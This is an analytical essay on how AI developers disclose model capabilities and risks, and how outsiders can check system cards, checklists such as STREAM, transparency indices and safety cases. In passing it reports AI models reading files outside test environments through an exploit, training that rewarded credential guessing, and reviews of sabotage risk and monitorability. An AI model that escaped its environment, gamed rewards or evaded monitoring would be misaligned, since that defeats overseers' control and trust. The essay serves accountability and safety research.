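# Narrative and Structured Disclosure by AI Developers, and What Outsiders Can Verify

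## What developers disclose and what it means to verify it

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards surround it and how dangerous the company judges it to be. Most of this is narrative disclosure, free text whose author decides what to cover and how to word it. Critics ask instead for structured disclosure, a report with a fixed list of defined fields, so that readers can see when a field is empty. In its strictest form, such a report is machine-readable, meaning that software can read each value and its meaning without interpreting prose. The choice matters most to outsiders, anyone the developer does not employ, because they must either trust the documents or find a way to check them.

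Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic gives two reasons for concluding that the model stays below a risk threshold for automated research. The company says that the model is not close to replacing its research staff, and that it has seen no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its AI work. How could a reader check the claim about acceleration?

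A reader who has only the card can verify very little. They would first need to know what "twice" is measured against, which is defined in a separate policy. As the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic compares overall progress in capabilities with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and counts only acceleration plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power. The evidence is also mostly inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of model use, of which the public saw summaries.

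In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later saw the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version put the central estimate just below two, more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mythos 5.1 came later, so this does not prove the September sentence false, but it does suggest a much closer call than the published wording conveyed.

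### The documents

The model card, the oldest of the documents in use, is a developer's short account of a model's uses, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, suggesting sections on intended and foreseeable unintended uses, performance across different groups and conditions, training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. Meta introduced the system card in 2022, arguing that a product often chains several models together and a card for one of them cannot describe the whole. The term "system card" now usually means a longer report, published with a new model, on the model's safety tests, its safeguards and the system around it.

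A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on when a model counts as dangerous and what the developer does in response. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and is the source of the 2× threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models together.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The form comes from hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. In a similar report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its 2025 AI models was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside organization, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

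Narrative and structured disclosure are the ends of a range. OpenAI's launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, which calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", is close to the narrative end. A model card with Mitchell's sections is somewhat more structured, since a reader can notice that a section is missing. Reporting standards add more structure, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes two of them. STREAM lists what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and at that time it covered chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. With a questionnaire, someone other than the developer writes the questions. OpenAI answered one from METR about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the answers made the evaluators more confident that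 the measured capabilities were not misleading. The structured end is a form with a schema, which defines the fields, their types and their relations so that software can test the form. Companies' financial accounts already have this structure. A system card is usually a mixture, with pages of argument around tables of scores.

### What the claims are about

The September card contains claims of very different kinds, and what would settle one of them is often useless for another.

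| Claim about | Example from the September card | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | With safeguards on, 12.80% of one attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks succeeded | A second run with the same model, attacker and settings |
| Training data | The data are a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data | The data, or a statistical trace of them in the model |
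| Safeguards | Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Attempts to get past them, and logs showing that they ran |
| Internal practice | Anthropic removed faulty training environments from future runs | Company records and interviews with staff |
| Judgements of risk | Alignment risk is "low rather than very low" | No single fact; a reader can only weigh the evidence and the argument |

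The sentence about acceleration belongs in two rows. It reports an internal measurement, and Anthropic uses it to support a judgement of risk.

### How a disclosure can fail

The simplest failure is a missing item. Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a web collection named CCNet. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that for LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". A missing test is harder to notice, because a card with dozens of results looks complete. Anthropic concedes in the September card that its automated audit of model behaviour has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. External evaluators, not these internal tests, caught recent incidents in which Anthropic's models reached beyond their test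 environments.

A claim as vague as "significantly safer" can't turn out wrong, because it doesn't say how much safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's November 2026 card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that the new model stays below the higher of two biological thresholds but asked what kind of number would have crossed it.

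Inconsistent numbers and labels are the one failure that a patient reader can find using only the document. The summary of Anthropic's September card attributes an incident of reading files outside a test environment to Mythos 5.1, while the body attributes it to Fable 5.1. The two models share the same weights, so the discrepancy matters little. Different versions of a test can also produce results that look inconsistent. On Anthropic's older version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; on the updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic prints both pairs and regards the differences as not meaningful. A reader who found the pairs in separate documents, without that explanation, would see a contradiction.

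Developers can publish false numbers without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic discovered that some test runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used the model's extended reasoning. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights a larger lapse, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (software filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so any claim of full coverage during those months would have been false even if the company had believed it.

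Developers sometimes edit system cards after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised its claims about alignment six days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a log of corrections from two days after release, some of them to figures that named the wrong model. Readers know of these edits because both companies logged them. To detect an undisclosed change, a reader would need a saved copy of the earlier text.

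### Lists for omissions, evidence for false claims

To notice an omission in a free-text disclosure, a reader needs a list of what the disclosure should contain, preferably one the developer did not write. NTIA describes the difficulty as distinguishing "obfuscation from unknowns". If a developer writes at length about architecture and briefly about training data, the reader cannot tell whether executives chose that emphasis or the system warranted it.

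An Anthropic experiment shows how much depends on having the list. Before publishing the September card, the company gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's review described the draft as accurate and placed its reservations in "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had grouped one incident with two similar observations that the card covers only in aggregate. The draft omitted one audit result that was within the margin of noise, and the published list of gaps in the audit left out some known ones. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations, and that the audit result was only noise. Those may be good reasons, but a public reader could not have raised these points, because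 the list in this case was the company's internal record. The exercise was also not outside assurance, since Anthropic chose both the reviewer and the question.

Somebody also has to decide what belongs on a disclosure list. Formal company reporting uses a test called materiality. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor, so a list that is complete for one user can be incomplete for another.

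A disclosure checklist can't expose a false claim, because a developer can fill every field with wrong values and the form will still look complete. Exposing a false claim takes evidence that the developer did not select. For example, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 using an exploit to read files, investigated, and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Neither method works on vague statements, because the topic counts as covered on the checklist and no evidence can contradict the wording.

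### Who the outsiders are

A public reader can use the published documents and the ordinary product to compare cards, but not to verify the acceleration claim. Mowshowitz could report from the cards that the November card's section on training did not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. When he disputed Anthropic's decision that the new model did not trigger the automated-research threshold, he relied on METR's estimate of an acceleration of about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3.

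Researchers usually have black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and see only its text outputs. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to words. Either allows a researcher to repeat some tests, provided the intended model answers. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, safeguards diverted about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through the older model's responses. An outside researcher who ran such a test could easily measure a mixture of the two models' behaviour. Only vetted organisations and individuals can get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

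An auditor, who is normally paid, gets the access set out in an agreement with the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would allow an auditor to rule out material deception.

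Access varies considerably even between the same evaluator and company. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction was less of an obstacle in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, apart from exceptions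 noted in the report, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A regulator's access comes from law and does not depend on the developer's consent, but the regulator may lack the staff or technical knowledge to use it.

By late 2026 these disclosures carry legal weight. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Cotra reports that in early November the company stated in its S-1, the filing that precedes a US share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Yet most third-party assessment still relies on public information and products, as Brundage and colleagues wrote in January. They point out that such information rarely includes precise test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

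### What each format is good for

Prose is most useful when a developer finds something unexpected. Anthropic reports in the September card that some training environments had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit spread to other environments. A form drawn up beforehand would probably not have a field for that. Prose also lets a developer explain the reasons for a judgement and how much doubt remains, as when Anthropic treats certain results as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. Fixed fields can also remain after they stop being useful. Anthropic plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. If the field were compulsory, Anthropic would have to keep publishing the scores.

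The same freedom would let a developer drop a test because the result was embarrassing. This risk is one argument for fields, and easier comparison is another. NTIA considers disclosure at the developer's discretion less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who come from sustainability reporting and have professional ties to an organisation that drafts disclosure recommendations, want standard topics, uniform methods and a predictable schedule.

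A defined field stating the baseline, period and method would have made it easier to see how the acceleration claim compares with other figures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR as finding that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so the two figures neither confirm nor contradict each other. Even with such a field, someone with access to the company's data would have to check whether the number was correct, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing itself could become "a checkbox exercise".

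## Model cards and system cards: finding what was left out

An outsider who suspects an omission can start with a completeness check, using a list of items that a card should contain and written rules for marking each one as complete, partial or missing. Two readers apply the rules separately and note the passage behind each mark. They then compare marks, settle their differences and calculate a score. They need only the published document, so anyone with the time can do it.

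### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for what to report about chemical and biological tests and how to report it. It has 28 criteria in six categories, revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
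| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and the answer format |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and computing budget behind the result |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, with a margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion |

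Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. Readers need to know how much of it was done because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard.

Some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and another three apply when a model does. Three apply when the developer compares the model with human participants, and two when it doesn't. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria.

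Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For example, a developer that tests its model on 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions earns half a point for reporting the 50, and a full point only if it also reports the 200 and explains how it chose the subset. A card that misses the minimum normally gets nothing, even if it includes some of the extra details. McCaslin and colleagues added the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts, but they consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion. The list of gaps is therefore more useful to a reader than the total score.

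Only information in the card itself counts, because the purpose is to give readers all the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's original paper reports expert scores but the developer doesn't repeat them in the card, the card fails that criterion.

Biological tests also involve details that a developer shouldn't publish, such as the name of a pathogen or a working method for getting past safeguards. STREAM lets the developer withhold these without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the card. For sample questions, redaction is often enough. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, black bars replace the pathogen, the genetic target and about 600 words of protocol, but a reader can still see how difficult the task is.

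Readers of an outside statement trust the independent body instead of the developer, so it matters who controls the wording. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, to prevent anyone from taking its findings out of context.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The cards came out before STREAM did, so the scores reflect what the developers chose to report without it.

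No card came close to meeting all the criteria. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19. But the developers left out different things. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the three cards, they found 16 of 23 at least partly met and eight fully met. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published.

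All three cards failed the remaining seven criteria. One of these requires a sample question. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and a reader couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a procedure. Another requires a full account of elicitation, which developers may keep short because the details could help attackers or competitors. A third requires a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what combination of results would have raised the overall risk level.

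Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could apply the same rules and disagree with some of their marks. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the differences and usually reached agreement, but they settled a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. Because time was short, only one researcher did the initial scoring of the Gemini card, though all three discussed it afterwards.

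Another assessment from the same year provides some evidence of that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table covering seven developers, credits Google with human as well as AI baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues found no human scores in the Gemini card. The assessors may have looked at different documents, or at different parts of one, but a reader who saw only one assessment wouldn't know about the discrepancy.

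The same table lists "None" for DeepSeek R1 under chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published no card or said too little for a useful comparison, so their results describe the more open companies. Their scores also don't reflect how late a card was published. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public commitments. The card that Reed and colleagues scored is dated June 27, so an outsider trying to judge the model in April had none of the information in it.

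### How an answer format concealed an improvement

Reed and colleagues give an example in which a small detail of test design changes what a reader would conclude. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's card reported a score of 59% for o3, the same as for the earlier model o1, so a reader would think o3 was no better at the task.

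OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio used the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format, so its scores could no longer reflect a real improvement.

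OpenAI's card disclosed the format as "single select multiple choice", and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. But the card didn't warn readers that this format might not separate the two models. STREAM treats naming the format as the minimum, and for full credit it asks the developer to point out and justify any departure from the designers' recommended method. A developer could meet the minimum and still leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI had explained its departure from the original format for the laboratory protocol test, which it changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

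OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the fall from 59% to 44% isn't purely an effect of the format. Comparing o3 with o1 within each format is more reliable.

Mixing test formats in a comparison is easy, and Reed and colleagues had to do it themselves. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so they added published scores from human experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

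### System cards in 2026

All three of those models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of a 2026 card. The 2026 cards do suggest progress on some of the old gaps. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's virology score as 0.574, compared with 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for human experts. Google omitted the comparison with experts in 2025, but here readers can see at once that the model scored more than twice as high as they did.

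Newer cards also give more detail about elicitation in places. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this was probably right, but questioned one of the tests behind it. Human participants had two to three hours for an RNA sequence design task, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that models process. Pricing the tokens at $50 and comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour, the reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources, and concluded that a larger budget might have raised its score.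 They could make this argument only because Anthropic had published the budget, the sort of detail that STREAM asks for and that the 2025 cards did not give in full.

However, much of the evidence now falls outside STREAM's scope. The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. It excludes red teaming, in which experts try to misuse a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform with a model's help. Anthropic used both for Mythos Preview. In the virology trial, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. According to the reviewers, Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on red teaming. Anthropic could therefore earn full marks under STREAM for reporting every benchmark in the card while explaining very little about its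 most important evidence.

A different problem with Google's recent cards is that they leave some information to other models' cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card under its headings for known limitations, acceptable usage, evaluation approach and safety policies. The July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations (Google DeepMind, 2026). Cross-references save repetition, and the models may well share many limitations, but someone deciding whether to let a model operate a robot presumably wants to know what can go wrong with robots in particular.

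Length is a poor guide to completeness. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he would pass quickly over the parts that had changed little since the previous cards. If a regular reviewer of these documents has to skim, readers could easily miss an omission in an otherwise familiar section. A checklist helps because it directs them to specific items.

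Scores also need dates, because a developer can revise a card after publishing it and two readers may score different versions. On September 22, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card saying it had updated some of the alignment tests, and put the new results in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix about always-on agents built on the model.

### Scoring companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies the same method to companies and covers far more than safety tests. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards;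 and 36 concern its distribution and use. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

The average score was just under 41. IBM received 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Companies were least open about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

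The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall certainly reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three top scorers. But Wan and colleagues also rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Most of the companies scored in both years still declined: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Because these declines combine the effects of the new indicators with changes in the companies' behaviour, I would put little weight on differences as small as Amazon's.

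Scores rose in 2024 because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records gains in all three domains, with the largest in the resources behind a model. Company participation still made a difference in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that wrote their own reports, including the top three. The research team compiled reports for the other six, including the bottom three. Companies that care about openness are probably more willing to write a report, but an outside team may also miss a disclosure that an employee would know where to find. A low score therefore means that diligent outsiders did not find the information, though it may still be public.

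### Letting software read the cards

Reading cards by hand is slow. The 2025 index took a year, and three researchers needed several rounds to score three cards with STREAM. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to automate the work in *AI Transparency Atlas*. For each item on their list, their software searches the web for a developer's documentation and passes the results to three language models. Each model labels the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. It then combines the labels into a score weighted towards safety, with safety evaluation counting for 25% and critical risks for 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

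Mamirov and colleagues also examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone, so software that searched for a fixed heading would miss most of these. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The researchers justify using Hugging Face by citing a study of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues as evidence that the platform is representative of documentation across the field. But many of its cards are short descriptions of shared models, so readers can infer little from their gaps about a 300-page system card.

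The automated scores need checking before anyone relies on them, because three language models can agree and all be wrong. STREAM asks developers who use a model to grade test answers whether they compared its grades with those of human experts, and the same question applies to a model that grades cards. Mamirov and colleagues also describe their framework as having 23 subsections, but their published table contains 36.

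For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models, converted them to a common format and used software to look for empty fields. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, there were results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings for these, while the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

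Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation on their list. But they had matching descriptive records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is probably one without such a record. Some of the missing information may exist in a paper that the software did not process. This problem is less likely to affect the finding about repeatability, though many of those results came from leaderboards, and a developer might have given the settings elsewhere.

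### Where a checklist can mislead

A high score is not evidence that a card is accurate. McCaslin and colleagues say that a card can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to discover the flaws. The method does draw out details that other people can check. Once a card includes the model version, temperature and output limit, someone else can try to reproduce the result. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Different settings or chance may account for many of these differences, but nobody can tell without knowing the settings. Such comparisons are also rare, since only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party.

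Entries without content, like Google's cross-references, are easier to deal with. A reader can avoid giving credit for them by following STREAM's practice of counting only what is in the document, instead of asking only whether there is a section on limitations. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to avoid questions that invite an empty answer. Asking how a developer created a test might produce generalities, so they ask for the qualifications of the people who wrote the grading criteria and whether anyone checked their work.

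Omissions are harder to detect when a criterion applies only in certain circumstances, such as when a developer departs from a benchmark's standard method. STREAM has several criteria of this kind. A reader who doesn't know about the departure can't tell that anything is missing, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that this kind of non-compliance will often leave the score unchanged. For some topics, STREAM instead requires an explicit denial if there is nothing to report. The developer must report any notable disagreement among its staff about the results or state that there was none, and it must give results under alternative test conditions or say that it did not try any. Saying nothing earns no credit, so a developer that wants to conceal something and still get credit has to make a false statement, which an auditor or a former employee could later expose.

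Developers can also tailor their disclosures to the list of questions they are scored on. This is partly the purpose of a list, and readers benefited from the new disclosures in 2024. But companies may do only enough to avoid embarrassment. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Changing the questions between editions makes it harder for companies to prepare for them, but it also makes trends in the scores less reliable.

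More basically, whoever writes the list of items to score decides what matters. xAI scored about 80% in the automated system of Mamirov and colleagues but 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The index assessed Grok 3 and gives a third of its points to data, computing and other resources, whereas the automated system covered other models and gave most weight to risks and safety. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes xAI as sharing no information about the risks of its models. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had sections on malicious use, loss of control, dangerous weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, so the company's practices may have changed as well. Readers need to know which list and which models were used to interpret either score.

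Reviewers who use other checklists find different gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn mostly from published guidelines. All ten cards explained the quality of the data or results, but developers tended to neglect explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy, none of which appears in STREAM. The best response is probably to use several lists, written by people with different interests, and to publish each one with its scores. Reuel and colleagues partly do this by presenting the same records differently to researchers and to policymakers, and by declining to assign grades.

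A list of this kind can't reveal a test that the developer ran but never mentioned. STREAM's readers score each test in the card, so leaving out an embarrassing test also keeps its gaps out of the score. Detecting the omission requires a record of what the developer planned to test, such as an advance registration.

A checklist also doesn't settle whether the evidence is strong enough. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card knew that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for reporting the number of experts, however many there were, so the reviewers had to argue for themselves that three was too few for a judgement of this importance.

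## Safety cases: checking an argument rather than a list

Whether three experts are enough depends on what the developer wants to conclude from their feedback. In a safety case, the developer must state a conclusion about safety, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so a reviewer can follow every step from a test score to a judgement of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to AI safety cases the safety engineering standard that a case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

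According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough. A list of good practices, such as following a standard or using state-of-the-art tests, is not sufficient. The developer must also state the conditions under which the argument holds. For example, an argument that relies on withdrawing the model if new dangers appear fails if anyone can copy the model.

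### How the argument is built

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes the rules for it. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a simpler alternative. Both fall between narrative and structured disclosure, because the notation fixes the types of box and the permitted links between them, but the author decides what to write in each one.

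*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) used CAE to lay out an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The example below is a much simplified version for an imaginary model, M.

| Part | In GSN | In CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Top goal | Top claim | M cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure |
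| Reasoning | Strategy | Argument | If M could do this, it would do well on certain test tasks, and it does badly on them |
| Smaller claims | Supporting goals | Sub-claims | The four claims listed below |
| Evidence | Solutions | Evidence | M's scores, the testers' logs and apprentices' scores on the same tasks |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side-claim | M will not gain the ability after release, for instance through new tools |

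The reasoning depends on four smaller claims:

1. The attacks that the developer considered include the easiest ones.
2. The tasks are a fair substitute for those attacks.
3. M did worse on the tasks than the apprentices.
4. The testers got the best performance that M is capable of.

Goemans and colleagues start from the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They suggest using expert opinion or experiments with human participants to show that the tasks are a fair substitute. To support the claim about the testers' effort, the standard version of this argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model still fail after the developer has trained it specifically on the tasks. There must also be reason to think that such training reliably brings out hidden ability.

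### How doubt adds up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten such claims, it would be about 60%. To be 95% confident in all four, the reviewer would need to be nearly 99% confident in each.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which the author doesn't have to support because GSN defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". If the reviewer gives the assumption 95% as well, the total falls to 77%.

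The claims are rarely independent. A team that misunderstands how attackers work might choose the wrong attacks and also design the wrong tasks. This overlap can raise the probability that all the claims are true, because errors that occur together make it less likely that at least one claim is false. If four claims each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all four are true is between 80%, if no two errors ever coincide, and 95%, if they always do.

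The 81% is not the probability that M is harmless. M might lack the ability even if the developer chose poor tasks, and the reasoning that connects the four claims to the conclusion might be wrong even if all four are true. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold because they think it would suggest more precision than current methods can deliver. The arithmetic is still a useful warning against accepting a long argument just because each step seems fairly likely to be true.

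A second line of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt. If a set of tasks and a trial with human participants would each miss a dangerous ability one time in ten, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it one time in a hundred. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) advises reviewers to check for this independence, since two pieces of evidence may rest on the same flawed model of the system.

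### What a reviewer can find

SCSC divides a review into steps. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, and asks for explanations where it is unclear, before challenging the reasoning and finally auditing the evidence. Working out the argument can be laborious when the document is in prose. SCSC calls this "industrial archaeology" and observes that reviewers who have to search for an argument often end up commenting on its presentation.

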